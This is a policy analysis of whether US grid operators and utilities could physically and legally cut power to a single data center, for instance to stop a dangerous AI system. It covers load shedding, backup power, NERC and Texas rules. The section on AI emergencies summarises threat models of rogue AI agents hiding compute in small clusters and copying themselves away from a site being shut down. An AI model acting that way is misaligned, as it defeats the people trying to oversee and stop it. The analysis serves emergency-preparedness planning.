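Austin's low outage count during Winter Storm Fern in January 2026 is evidence about the weather, tree trimming and sturdier equipment, but almost no evidence of whether the city could now rotate a large load shed. About 4,000 Austin Energy customers were without power at the storm's peak, compared with 170,000 in a 2023 storm and 220,000 in 2021, according to Reporting Texas (2026). The 2023 outages came from ice that broke trees and power lines, whereas most of those in 2021 came from ERCOT's orders.

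A utility can have enough circuits to rotate outages and still fail to do so. In December 2022, Duke Energy's rotation software failed in the Carolinas during a far smaller load shed than the one in Texas.

CenterPoint Energy warns customers in its *CEHE Load Shed Document* that in an extreme emergency it may be unable to rotate outages without endangering the grid, and that some people may lose power "for an extended period of time".

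## Could a grid operator physically cut off one chosen facility?

A utility can usually disconnect a very large data center without affecting its neighbors, because sites of that size tend to have their own substations. But this cuts off only the power the utility delivers. Most data centers have batteries and generators that keep the computers running, and some produce their own electricity all the time.

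### Three ways to power a data center

A small data center of a few megawatts may share a feeder with shops, offices and homes. If the utility opens that feeder's breaker, everyone on it loses power, as Allen Nye's neighbors did in 2021. To cut off the data center alone, the utility generally has to send a crew to its connection, which takes much longer than opening a breaker from the control room. Many data centers also pay for a second feeder in case the first fails. The utility would have to open that one too, which might black out a second group of neighbors.

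A single feeder cannot carry enough power for a large site, so data centers that draw 50 MW or more usually connect to the transmission system through a dedicated substation, often one fed by more than one line. The utility can open the breakers there without cutting power to any other customer. These data centers, which include many of the largest AI sites, are physically the easiest to cut off.

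Shutting down a data center could also disrupt other companies that use it. Many data centers rent space to dozens of businesses, and a cloud provider's site may run software for thousands. If the site were shut down to stop one AI system, a hospital's records or a bank's payments could go down too, unless their owners had copies running elsewhere. Only the data center's own staff can cut off a single tenant, because the utility's breaker is outside the building and cannot separate one tenant's servers from another's.

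Some data centers have on-site power plants, usually gas turbines or engines. The Colossus supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, ran partly on gas turbines while it waited for more grid capacity. A utility can disconnect such a site from the grid, but the site loses only its grid power. The utility has no breaker to open if the site has no grid connection.

NERC load shedding does not stop generators that the grid operator doesn't control. A grid operator can instruct a power plant whose operator has registered with NERC, but a plant that serves only the building next to it may not have had to register. Officials would need the owner's cooperation or a separate legal power over the owner to stop such a plant.

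### Load shedding aimed at one place

Grid operators already direct load shedding at particular places when a transmission line is overloaded. The location matters because power spreads over every available path, so only part of what a customer draws flows over any one line:

relief on the line = megawatts disconnected × share of that power the line was carrying

Suppose a line is 50 MW over its limit. If half of a data center's power arrives over that line, disconnecting 100 MW at the data center removes the overload. In a town that gets only a tenth of its power over the line, the operator would have to disconnect 500 MW to get the same result. The operator would therefore prefer to cut the data center, regardless of who the customers are.

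On May 25, 2025, MISO ordered about 600 MW of load shed in southeastern Louisiana, and about 100,000 customers in and around New Orleans lost power for several hours. MISO as a whole had enough generation that day, but two nuclear plants in the region were out of service, and the transmission lines could not safely bring in enough power to replace them. MISO said it gave the order to prevent a larger outage.

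Even in New Orleans, MISO specified an area and an amount, and the local utilities chose the circuits. Utilities have fewer circuits to choose from when the area is smaller, as in the 140 MW cut that MISO and a local transmission operator made in February 2021. If one data center accounts for most of the demand behind an overloaded line, an order to shed load there in practice means cutting off that data center.

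But the line has to be overloaded. The reliability coordinator and often the neighboring operators can see the flow on a major line, so their readings would contradict an operator who invented an overload. A false claim about reserves would be harder for them to check.

### What keeps running after the cut

When grid power fails, a data center's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over immediately. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (January 2025) describes the main designs. Some data centers use battery systems of 2 to 5 MW, each supporting a large block of equipment. Others put a 3 to 4 kW battery in each server rack. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

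UPS batteries typically last 5 to 15 minutes at full load, and backup generators usually start in well under a minute. The Uptime Institute's tier standard, a common rating system for data centers, requires at least 12 hours of generator fuel on site. Many operators store enough for one to three days and have contracts for further deliveries. Gas turbines supplied by a pipeline don't rely on stored fuel, so they can run for months.

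A data center with full backup power might keep computing normally for a day or more after a utility cut it off. Its network equipment normally has the same backup power, so its outside connections could stay up too. That would leave time to copy an AI system to another site.

Some AI sites would stop much sooner. Backup power for several hundred megawatts of AI chips is expensive, and model training can survive an interruption because the software regularly saves checkpoints of its progress. Microsoft has said it built at least one large AI site without generators or a UPS for the chips. If the utility cut power there, the chips would stop at once. The checkpoints would remain on disk, though, so the owner could resume from the last one when power returned or move the files to another data center.

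Grid operators sometimes want data centers to use their backup power. On the evening of July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, PJM warned large customers in three utility areas around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia that they might have to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. According to ReliabilityFirst, the regional body that enforces NERC standards in much of PJM's territory, PJM never had to give the order. The order would have freed power for other customers while letting the data centers keep running, but someone who wanted to stop an AI system would need its data center to shut down.

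### The Northern Virginia data center trips

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. Since July 2024, three line faults there have each caused more than a gigawatt of data center load to disconnect from the grid without warning. These events are the best available evidence of what would happen if an operator suddenly cut off a very large site.

The first was on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrester, which protects equipment from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Relays took the line out of service within a few hundredths of a second. Most line faults are temporary, so utility equipment automatically tries to switch the line back on. This fault was permanent, and each attempt caused another short circuit. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal six times in 82 seconds.

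A UPS can easily cover a dip that short. But NERC found that many of the data centers also had controls that count the dips and, after several in quick succession, move the site to backup power until staff switch it back by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid together for this reason. In total, roughly 1,500 MW left, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment.

A second event, on February 17, 2025, was about the same size. The third, on July 22, 2026, was the largest PJM has experienced. Wharton (2026) described the sequence to PJM's members in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, along with preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. A wire pulled out of its fitting on a 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the fitting overheat. Relays again cleared the fault correctly, and the line again tried to reconnect.

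Data centers drawing about 2,970 MW switched to backup. The lost demand pushed the voltage up, and about a minute later the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW of demand to disconnect. Together, these exceed the net drop of about 3,800 MW, and the preliminary timelines from PJM and Dominion don't match exactly.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
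| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to recover | About 4 minutes for frequency | Within 9 minutes for PJM's balance of supply and demand |
| Load back on the grid | Most of it only after hours | Within 30 minutes |

The sudden surplus of generation raised the frequency. In 2026 much of the surplus flowed into neighboring areas, and PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 MW in half a minute. PJM's control room told power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 that NERC's rules allowed.

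Voltage rises when load disappears because the lines are carrying less power. In 2024 it reached 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by switching off capacitor banks, which support voltage when lines are heavily loaded. In 2026 some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators switched on reactors, which lower voltage.

The event probably had little effect on the data centers themselves. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that after such a transfer the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Dominion also found that one data center had fed current back into the damaged line, so a utility cannot assume a line is dead just because its own breakers are open.

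### Would a sudden cut endanger the grid?

Disconnecting a single facility would probably pose little danger to the eastern grid as a whole. If the frequency rise is roughly proportional to the load lost, disconnecting a 500 MW data center would raise the frequency by 0.01 to 0.02 Hz. In July 2026, the operators absorbed the loss of more than seven times that much load with no warning. Before a planned cut, they could reduce generation and adjust the voltage equipment.

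Texas has less margin because its grid is smaller. At ERCOT's minimum safe inertia, losing 1,000 MW of demand would at first raise the frequency by 0.3 Hz per second, according to the formula used for shortages. Other equipment would respond within a second or so, but an operator would still have good reason not to disconnect 1,000 MW at once.

Local voltage is the bigger concern. The second wave in July 2026 started because some data centers dropped off the grid, which raised the voltage for others. An operator who abruptly disconnected one large site in a dense cluster could cause its neighbors to switch to backup power too. The neighbors would probably keep computing, but the grid would lose much more load than the operator intended.

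Asking the site to reduce its demand in steps would avoid most of this, but it would require the site's cooperation and give its owner notice of the cut.

Reconnection needs similar care. NERC warned that reconnecting large loads without coordination could cause new problems with voltage and the balance of supply and demand, and advised operators to agree in advance on how fast a site may increase its use. If a court or a senior official reversed the decision to cut off a large data center, the utility could not safely restore the data center's full load immediately.

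### The rules that NERC and PJM sent to FERC

The trips have led regulators to write rules for data centers themselves. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, which is unrelated to level 3 of an energy emergency. In it, NERC (2026) told the organizations on its register to act on the modeling, operation, protection and control of computational loads. They had to respond by August 3. NERC submitted its first standards for these loads to FERC in November.

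Meier summarized the three standards as they stood in August, before the final ballot:

- CLO-001 covers studies and data. Utilities would study each large data center before it connects, and the owner would have to supply an accurate computer model of how the site responds to disturbances. The data would include the expected uses or behavior of the computing equipment.
- CLO-002 covers daily operation. Data center owners would have to obey Operating Instructions from transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators. Grid operators and data centers would need working lines of communication, and data center staff would have to train in taking spoken instructions.
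- CLO-003 covers protection settings and recording. Data centers would have to record when their own circuit breakers operate.

CLO-002 matters most for a deliberate cut because, if FERC approves the duty as drafted, a grid operator could tell the data center to reduce its demand without going through the utility. NERC's definition of a computational load site includes buildings used for "artificial intelligence training, deployment, and delivery".

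If instructed, the data center's staff could shut down equipment running on backup power, which the utility's breaker cannot do. But the grid operator would have no obvious reliability reason to ask for this, because shutting down a site's computers does nothing for the grid once the site is running on its own generators.

The definition also covers only sites that draw power through equipment connected to the bulk-power system, so it would exclude a data center that runs entirely on its own turbines. It would exclude sites below the 50 MW threshold too, although POWER Magazine notes that an earlier NERC draft would have covered loads from 20 MW at 60 kilovolts. A company could run a capable AI model on far less than 50 MW, even if training the largest models takes more.

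PJM's November 16 filing addresses the cause of the trips. It would require large computational loads to "ride through" ordinary disturbances by staying connected during brief changes in voltage and frequency. NERC left this requirement out of its first set of standards and expects to add it in 2027. PJM wants its rule to take effect on January 16, 2027 (PJM, 2026). Existing sites would have to comply within a year of that date or of starting commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves about 10 gigawatts of such load and expects to add up to 30 more by 2030.

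David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, told members in September that the current situation "is unsustainable and needs to be addressed" (PJM, 2026). Other grid operators have similar plans. Texas's ride-through rules took effect on August 1, 2026, and CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements* (2026) proposes requirements for data centers in California, including those that train AI.

Ride-through rules would do little to make a deliberate cut more effective. They are meant to stop a data center from disconnecting from the grid during a voltage dip that lasts a fraction of a second. When a utility opens the breakers and leaves them open, the voltage does not come back, and the backup system still starts. PJM would make compliance a condition of connecting and operating new sites, which might let it keep a particular data center off the grid, but only for failing a technical requirement.

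### Cutting power in an AI emergency

Researchers who plan for AI emergencies have paid more attention to containment in general than to the power grid. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 paper by Somani and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, defines loss of control as human oversight failing to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It recommends that governments and AI companies prepare to detect, escalate and contain such incidents.

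A power cut takes preparation because somebody has to know which buildings to disconnect. A grid operator knows how much electricity a data center draws, but not which models it is running or where else copies exist. The AI company or its cloud provider would have to supply that information. If they were willing to help, they could usually stop the AI system in software faster than a utility could send a crew. Cutting the power is most useful when the company refuses to stop the system, or has tried and failed.

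Companies serve popular AI models from many data centers, often in several countries and on several companies' clouds, and some spread a single training run across distant sites. Disconnecting one data center would reduce the available computing power but leave the others running. NERC's standards cover the contiguous United States, much of Canada and a small part of Mexico, so an American grid operator could not cut power to a copy running in Europe or Asia.

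Another 2025 RAND paper, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI that has already spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools to hunt down the rogue system. Vermeer found serious problems with all three. The pulses, for example, would damage power grids and electronics over enormous areas, including those that people need to survive. People would consider such options only if they thought that turning off a few known data centers would not work.

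A rogue system might also avoid large data centers. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes AI agents that earn or steal money, acquire computing power and hide it in many small clusters. The paper argues that authorities could find such a population very hard to shut down once it was established. A cluster that draws a few hundred kilowatts looks to a utility like any other commercial customer, so even an operator willing to disconnect it would not know which feeder to open.

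## Do the emergency rules allow a cut for any reason other than reliability?

NERC's emergency standards authorize operators to cut off customers only to protect the grid. They don't let an operator disconnect a data center because of the software it runs, but they offer only weak protection against such a cut. A utility may choose almost any customer to disconnect during a real shortage, and it has to obey an order to cut load before anyone can check whether the shortage is real.

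### What counts as reliability

The limit starts with section 215 of the Federal Power Act, where Congress defined a reliability standard as a requirement "to provide for reliable operation of the bulk-power system". Reliable operation means keeping the grid's equipment within its thermal, voltage and stability limits, so that a sudden disturbance or the unexpected failure of a component does not break the grid into pieces or set off failures that spread from one component to the next.

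The emergency rules concern the physical state of the grid. Congress also barred NERC and FERC from using section 215 to enforce standards for the "adequacy or safety of electric facilities or services", and left those subjects to the states. Since a federal reliability standard can't regulate the safety of electric service, it presumably can't regulate the safety of a customer's computers either.

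The word "adequacy" does not exclude load shedding, even though a shortage of power is a problem of adequacy. FERC distinguishes adequacy, which means having enough electricity to meet demand, from the grid's ability to withstand sudden disturbances. Load shedding belongs with the second because it adds no power but keeps a shortage from causing the grid to collapse.

NERC's texts also tie emergency action to reliability. Its glossary defines an Emergency as an abnormal grid condition that needs automatic or immediate manual action to prevent or limit transmission or generation failures that could harm reliability. The purpose of EOP-011-4 is to make sure that operators have plans for such emergencies and coordinate them. Part 2.2.10 of the standard, in NERC's *Emergency Operations* (2026), requires a balancing authority to plan for the effects of cold and extreme weather on reliability.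 TOP-001-6, NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, is meant to prevent instability, uncontrolled separation and cascading outages.

EOP-011-4 gives special treatment to certain gas facilities, and FERC approved this because those facilities fuel power plants. By the same logic, a data center's activities would matter under the standard only if they affected the grid.

### The argument for a wider reading

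A lawyer who wanted to use these rules against a chosen facility could find some support in them. EOP-011-4 does not rank customers once the utility has dealt with critical loads and automatic relays, so cutting a data center first does not violate it. Operators also act immediately and answer questions afterward, and the utility generally has to obey an order to shed load.

The duty to obey is the strongest part of the argument that the rules allow a cut for other reasons. NERC's definition of an Operating Instruction does not require the command to serve reliability, and TOP-001-6 requires a distribution provider to comply with "each" such instruction from its transmission operator or balancing authority. The duty to act for reliability falls on the operator who gives the instruction. Read literally, the standard would require a utility to obey an instruction to disconnect a data center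 even if the operator's reason had nothing to do with the grid.

That reading is too broad. FERC can approve a standard only if it provides for reliable operation, so it had no power to create a general duty to disconnect whomever an operator names. The freedom to choose which customers to cut applies only when the grid needs a cut. Operators act without prior review because a grid can collapse in minutes, and that reason does not apply when the grid is healthy.

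The possibility that a dangerous AI system might one day attack the grid's control systems is not a cybersecurity incident under Section 215. The statute includes such incidents among the disturbances the grid must withstand, but Congress defined one as a malicious act or suspicious event that disrupts, or attempts to disrupt, devices essential to reliable operation. If a worry about what a system might do later counted, an operator could disconnect almost any customer with capable computers.

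A court would probably accept the narrower reading, but it would hear the case long after the utility had opened the breakers. The practical danger therefore depends on who has to cooperate in the first hours, which varies greatly between situations.

### A real shortage and a named facility

Suppose power plants fail in a cold spell and a grid operator orders a utility to shed 500 MW. A state official then calls the utility and asks it to include a particular 200 MW data center in the cut.

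The grid operator doesn't have to know about the request. The utility's managers would have to agree, and its control room staff would have to open the breakers at the data center's substation. A site that large is usually not on the rotation list, so the staff would have to depart from the list or change it beforehand.

The utility may refuse, because the official is not one of the three kinds of operator whose instructions bind it and because it can satisfy the order by cutting 500 MW elsewhere. The answer would be different if a state or regional rule already required large customers to be cut first.

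If the utility agrees, its decision would be hard to overturn. It had to shed 500 MW from some customers anyway. In KUT's Austin example, half a megawatt served about 100 homes, and at that rate disconnecting the data center would spare about 40,000 homes. The utility might well persuade a regulator with that explanation, even one who suspected that the official had other reasons for calling.

The cut could last as long as the shortage, which was almost eight hours for the Tennessee Valley Authority in December 2022 and about 70 hours in Texas in 2021. EOP-011-4 does not require utilities to rotate outages, so the data center could be off the whole time. Once the grid operator authorizes the utility to restore everyone, the utility has no reliability reason to leave one site disconnected.

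Switching records would show that the data center stayed off while outages rotated among other customers. That would be suspicious but not conclusive, because many Texas feeders also stayed off for days in 2021 for purely technical reasons. The official's request would be better evidence, but the control room's recorded phone lines would capture it only if the official called there. A call to an executive's mobile phone would not appear in the operating logs.

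### A shortage that does not exist

Using a false emergency to cut off a chosen site would require a dishonest grid operator and, in most cases, a cooperative utility, because the utility chooses the circuits. It would also cut off many other customers. For example, Oncor's share of a statewide order is about 36 percent, and ERCOT orders load shed in 100 MW blocks, so ERCOT would have to order 900 MW for Oncor's share to cover a 300 MW data center. Other utilities would have to cut about 575 MW, or roughly 115,000 homes at the Austin rate, and Oncor could still meet its share without cutting off the data center.

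A transmission operator that invented a local overload could order load shed in one small area, perhaps at one substation, which would affect fewer people. But under TOP-001-6 it must tell its reliability coordinator, and other operators it knows are affected, about any operations that could cause an emergency. It must also report what it did to bring an overloaded part of the system back within limits. So it would also have to deceive the coordinator or have the coordinator's help.

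Doubting the shortage does not give the utility a right to refuse the order. Its staff could see that the frequency was normal, but that would not rule out a shortage, because the frequency was also nearly normal when the Texas load shed began. They could ask questions while carrying out the order and argue afterwards that the standard does not cover an instruction based on a lie.

A false claim of a shortage would be difficult to keep up for more than a few hours. Neighboring operators who saw the alert would offer spare power, and the operator who had invented the shortage would have to refuse it. Generator operators would know that they had unused capacity. In ERCOT, which declares its own alerts, fewer people would have to take part in the deception at the start, but generator operators would still be watching the reserves.

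Transmission operators can discard some records of a false overload sooner than others. They must keep evidence of their half-hourly system checks for only 30 days and voice recordings for 90. The requirement is 12 months for evidence of the steps they took to relieve an overload, and three years for evidence of any breach of the limits that protect a whole region. An investigator who arrived after two months might find the operator's explanation of the cut but no copy of the system check meant to justify it.

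A small cut might also avoid a formal report. A reporting rule in force in 2011 covered firm load shedding of 100 MW or more, according to Power Magazine's *FERC Offers Guidance on NERC Penalty Notices*. An operator could have disconnected an 80 MW data center without having to file a report under that rule.

### A facility that endangers the grid

The standards do support cutting off a single customer whose own demand threatens reliability. If a data center's demand swung by hundreds of megawatts every few seconds, enough to shake nearby generators, the transmission operator would have to act to maintain reliability. It could instruct the utility to disconnect the site even without a general shortage. TOP-001-6 gives it this authority, so it would not need to use the load shedding plan.

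The utility would have almost no grounds to refuse the order unless opening the breakers was unsafe. The data center's owner could object that the operator had a milder option. If running at half power would stop the swings, a complete disconnection would be hard to defend once that reduction could be arranged.

This cut could lawfully last the longest of the four, perhaps for weeks, because reconnecting the site would bring the danger back. Data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid during voltage dips in July 2024 and again in July 2026. If a data center kept doing this, the operator might likewise keep it disconnected until the owner changed its protection settings. But the owner could get the power back by fixing the electrical problem. An official who wanted the AI system stopped would then have no reliability grounds for keeping the site disconnected, even if it immediately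 resumed running the same model.

A pretext is easier to expose when the operator blames the site for a problem such as voltage swings than when the stated reason is a shortage. The operator should have measurements of the swings from before the cut, and the owner would have its own meter readings to compare. If the swings continued after the site went off, the site probably wasn't causing them.

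An AI system attacking the grid's control systems from a data center would also be a reliability problem, since section 215 covers attempted disruption. An operator could reasonably order the site's power cut while investigating. But this would be a poor remedy, because backup generators would keep the computers running and the attack could continue over the internet. Blocking the site's network connections would be more effective. Congress has also provided for this situation separately. *Critical electric infrastructure security*, in the U.S. Code, defines a "grid security emergency" to include the imminent danger of a malicious electronic act that could disrupt the devices on which the grid depends.

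### A request with no grid emergency

Suppose a federal agency asks a grid operator to disconnect a data center, saying that the AI system there is dangerous and making no claim about the grid. NERC's standards neither authorize the operator to comply nor require it to.

The operator could decline, and the agency could then approach the utility. The utility could also decline, and the NERC duty to comply would not apply, because an agency's request is not an Operating Instruction. If the operator passed the request on as its own instruction, the utility would find it harder to refuse. But the utility could point out that the operator had given a reason unrelated to reliability, which is a far better basis for refusing than a private suspicion about reserves.

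A utility that cut off a customer for a reason other than reliability would be acting on its own responsibility. The standards don't provide for such a cut, so they set no time limit on it, and a return to normal conditions wouldn't end it. The cut would last until the utility changed its mind or a court ordered it to reconnect the customer.

The request states its purpose, so there would be no pretext to expose. The evidence would become important if somebody later changed the stated reason. If an operator logged an overload an hour after a recorded call about AI, that entry would be very damaging to the operator.

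Officials have other legal routes to a cut, including emergency orders under the Federal Power Act, state orders, court orders and the terms of a customer's contract. Whether any of these would support a particular cut depends on its own conditions. The utility would use its breakers to make the cut, but the authority would have to come from one of these routes.

### Undue discrimination

Federal law also restricts how operators divide up a cut. FERC's *Open Access Transmission Tariff* (2020) is the model for the terms on which utilities across most of the country use each other's transmission lines. It requires the transmission company and a utility that depends on its network to agree on load shedding procedures before service starts. They use those procedures when the company finds that a system contingency makes them necessary.

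When a line is overloaded and cheaper measures have failed, the company must cut back the deliveries that will relieve it, without discriminating. Where practicable, it shares the reduction between its own customers and the dependent utility in proportion to their loads:

utility's share of the reduction = total reduction × utility's load ÷ total load

Suppose a small city utility accounts for 5 percent of the load and the company needs a 400 MW reduction. The city's proportionate share is 20 MW. If the company told the city to cut 200 MW, the full demand of one data center there, it would be asking for ten times that share. The tariff bans only *undue* discrimination, so unequal treatment is lawful if it has a proper justification. The company might have a good engineering reason, such as most of the data center's power flowing over the overloaded line. If it didn't, the city would have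 a strong complaint.

One clause of the tariff goes beyond reliability. It lets the transmission company interrupt service without liability where continuing it "would endanger persons or property". This more naturally refers to electrical dangers, such as a damaged line that could electrocute someone or start a fire, because the company must also follow good utility practice. An official might argue that an AI system out of human control fits the words exactly, but even on that reading the official could not use the clause to make the company interrupt service. The company also provides this service to a whole utility, not to one of that utility's customers.

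That last point limits how much the tariff protects a data center. Its ban on discrimination mainly covers differences in treatment between the transmission company's own customers and those of other utilities. A data center that buys its power from the local utility is usually not a party to the tariff, so it might have to rely on the utility to complain. The tariff also doesn't govern most transmission within ERCOT, where FERC's powers over rates do not apply.

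If a NERC standard conflicts with a regional grid operator's tariff, section 215 requires the operator to keep following the tariff until FERC has found a conflict and ordered a change, and the change has taken effect.

### The duty to serve

State law is usually the better protection for the data center. A utility with an assigned territory generally has to serve every customer there who pays and follows its terms. It may disconnect a customer for reasons listed in its approved rules, such as unpaid bills or dangerous equipment, and it usually has to give notice unless there is immediate danger. The details vary by state, and city-owned utilities and cooperatives often answer to a council or board instead of the state regulator.

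This duty has to allow for emergencies, or no utility could ever shed load. The utility may interrupt service to protect the grid, and its rules usually limit what the affected customers can recover for their losses. When there is no emergency, the ordinary duty applies.

The utility can therefore sometimes rely on its duty to serve when refusing an Operating Instruction that would violate "regulatory, or statutory requirements". State law permits interruptions in a real shortage, so the duty gives the utility no grounds to refuse then. If an operator openly ordered a cut for some other purpose, the cut would probably breach state law, and the utility could refuse it. The duty is much less useful if the operator hides the purpose well, because the utility's staff wouldn't know they had grounds to refuse.

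States keep their own authority over the safety and reliability of electric service, and a state might try to use it to order a data center disconnected. If the order appeared to conflict with a NERC reliability standard, NERC or an affected company could ask FERC to decide whether it did. FERC would have 90 days to rule and could suspend the order in the meantime. An order to disconnect one customer safely might not conflict with any standard, and the data center's owner would have to take its other objections to a state court or regulator.

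### Penalties and past cases

FERC can impose fines of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day under section 316A of the Federal Power Act. It set that maximum in January 2025, and the eCFR, the government's online collection of federal regulations, still listed it in August 2026. A three-day violation could bring a fine of up to about $4.75 million.

It is less clear that a cut made for an improper reason would violate a NERC standard. TOP-001-6 requires an operator to act to maintain reliability, and the only violation NERC describes for that requirement is a failure to do so. An operator that kept the grid stable but also disconnected one data center for an official might argue that it had met the requirement. Investigators would have an easier case if the operator had lied to the reliability coordinator or departed from its emergency plan. The fines apply to users, owners and operators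 of the grid, so an official who merely asked for the cut would not be liable.

FERC can act on a complaint, and even against a company that is "about to engage" in a violation. But it must first give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which would probably take too long to help a customer who loses power ten minutes after the operator's call. A NERC fine can take effect no earlier than the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC.

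Past enforcement has encouraged operators to shed load. In 2011, after reviewing an $80,000 penalty against California's Turlock Irrigation District, FERC said it would not punish operators for load shedding that the standards require. Failing to shed load when required could increase a penalty, and so could losing load through a violation, because of the harm to customers. FERC's assurance would not cover a cut that the grid did not need, but an operator unsure whether a cut is needed has more reason to fear cutting too little than too much.

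*NERC Case Notes*, from the law firm White & Case, gives the same impression in its summaries of cases under EOP-003, the older load shedding standard. The penalties in these examples often cover other violations too.

| Company | Failure | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PacifiCorp, Utah, 2008 | Waited 92 minutes to start shedding load, then cut 183 of the 300 MW ordered | $3,925,000 |
| American Electric Power, Michigan, 2010 | Shed no load while a line was over its emergency rating for three hours | $225,000 |
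| American Electric Power, Texas, 2011 | Cut too little for 82 of 483 minutes | $200,000 |
| Louisiana Energy and Power Authority, audit | Had not authorized its operators to order manual load shedding | $25,000 |
| City of College Station, Texas, 2011 | Cut too little for 88 of 414 minutes | $12,000 |
| Brownsville Public Utilities Board, Texas, 2011 | Reconnected more load than it was disconnecting, while tracking its feeders on a paper easel | $10,000 |

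During the 2011 Texas freeze, American Electric Power cut less load than its share, while other utilities cut about 900 MW more than theirs. Texas RE treated the excess as a mitigating factor in American Electric Power's case because it had made up for the company's shortfall.

No published enforcement case or formal complaint appears to involve an operator using load shedding against a chosen customer or for a purpose unrelated to the grid. This is some evidence that it has not happened openly, but weak evidence that it has never happened. In the published load-shedding cases, investigators looked at how many megawatts a utility cut and how quickly, and had no reason to examine which customers it had chosen. A customer who lost power during a real emergency might never suspect that the operator had singled it out.

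## Can large data centers be put first in line for disconnection?

Texas now requires large new electricity customers to take part in load shedding and lets ERCOT disconnect some of them before utilities start disconnecting homes. PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., proposed a similar but broader rule. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on October 9, 2026, partly because states, rather than a regional grid operator, regulate service to retail customers.

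### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Until recently, rotating outages in Texas usually spared data centers on the high-voltage transmission system. On June 20, 2025, Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which changes this for new customers in ERCOT's area. The law contains four provisions on curtailing these customers, which means making them reduce their electricity use partly or completely.

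| Section of the Texas Utilities Code | Loads covered | Who gives the instruction | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39.170(a) | New transmission-voltage loads of any size | The utility, after ERCOT orders load shed | During firm load shed |
| 37.0561(e) | New loads of 75 MW or more with large backup generators | ERCOT, through the utility | After ERCOT has used nearly all the services it buys in the market |
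| 39.169 | New loads of 75 MW or more that share a site with an existing power plant | ERCOT, under the state commission's conditions | During an actual or expected emergency |
| 39.170(b) | Loads of 75 MW or more that volunteer for payment | ERCOT | Before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice |

Section 39.170(a) applies during ordinary load shedding. Each utility that serves a transmission-voltage customer must develop a protocol for curtailing that customer, and must have the necessary equipment in place before the customer connects. ERCOT must make sure that utilities do this. ERCOT still orders each utility to shed a set number of megawatts, but the utility can now get some of them from a data center. The utility must confer with the customer "to the extent feasible", so a data center might shut down its computers in steps instead of losing all its power at once.

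This provision has no minimum size. According to the law firm Butler Snow's summary, *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, it covers all non-critical loads that connect at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025. Data centers that connected by that date are exempt, as are critical natural gas facilities and "critical load industrial customers", plants where a loss of power would endanger people on the premises. It would be hard for a data center to qualify as one by storing a hospital's records, because the people in danger would be at the hospital.

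The law does not require utilities to disconnect these customers first. According to a Texas House committee analysis, it aims to protect residential customers by "requiring large loads to share the load shed obligation". A utility could cut its new data centers before its other customers or at the same time.

### Sites with backup generators

Section 37.0561(e) comes closer to putting data centers first. It covers customers whose backup generators can serve at least half of the site's demand and cannot send power to the grid. These customers must tell their utility about the generators, and the utility passes the information to ERCOT. As a shortage approaches, ERCOT may warn them that they may need to act. Once it has used all available market services except those that respond to frequency, ERCOT may direct the utility to make a customer run its generators or reduce its demand. ERCOT can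 do this before it orders rotating outages.

A data center that switches to its own generators has complied in full, and its computers keep running. If the backup covers only 60 percent of the site, the owner would have to turn off the rest. The law does not allow a site to exceed air pollution limits, so a site whose permit restricts its diesel engines to a few hours a year might have to turn off equipment even though the engines work.

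Under this provision, ERCOT can call early on sites with generators, but those sites can keep computing, so the call may not stop an AI system. A site without generators would stop computing at once if it were cut off, but the provision doesn't cover it, and its utility can curtail it only when firm load shed begins.

The new law gives utilities a reliable way to get megawatts from a large customer in an emergency, which they often lacked in 2021. The nickname "kill switch", used in press reports, overstates this curtailment power. No state official can order a cut under any of the four provisions, the utility's authority under section 39.170(a) lasts only as long as the load shed does, and the law does not address what a customer's computers are running.

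When Abbott signed the law, the trade publication Utility Dive described it as pairing mandatory curtailment with a voluntary program. Customers who volunteer stay off until the energy emergency alert ends or they can safely return. Those who already cut their use when wholesale prices rise cannot join, presumably because ERCOT would be paying for reductions it would get anyway.

### Sharing a site with a power plant

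Section 39.169 deals with a different problem, which arises when a data center moves in next to an existing power plant and takes electricity directly from it. Data centers can often get power sooner this way. But the plant was already supplying the grid, so if the data center uses its whole output, other customers lose that supply even though the plant is still open.

The plant's owner must therefore notify ERCOT before starting a net metering arrangement, in which one meter records only the difference between what the plant produces and what the data center uses. ERCOT has 120 days to study the effects. The Public Utility Commission of Texas then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, deny it, or impose conditions "necessary to maintain system reliability". If the commission misses the deadline, the arrangement goes ahead as though approved.

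The conditions can require the data center to reduce its load during certain events. For plants whose output operators can turn up on demand, the commission must require the plant, at ERCOT's direction, to make at least as much capacity available before an expected emergency as it did before the data center arrived.

The section covers only plants that were registered with ERCOT as stand-alone generators on September 1, 2025, so a company that builds a new plant for its data center avoids these conditions. It also exempts plants that first registered with a large load beside them and plants in which the data center's parent company held a majority interest on January 1, 2025.

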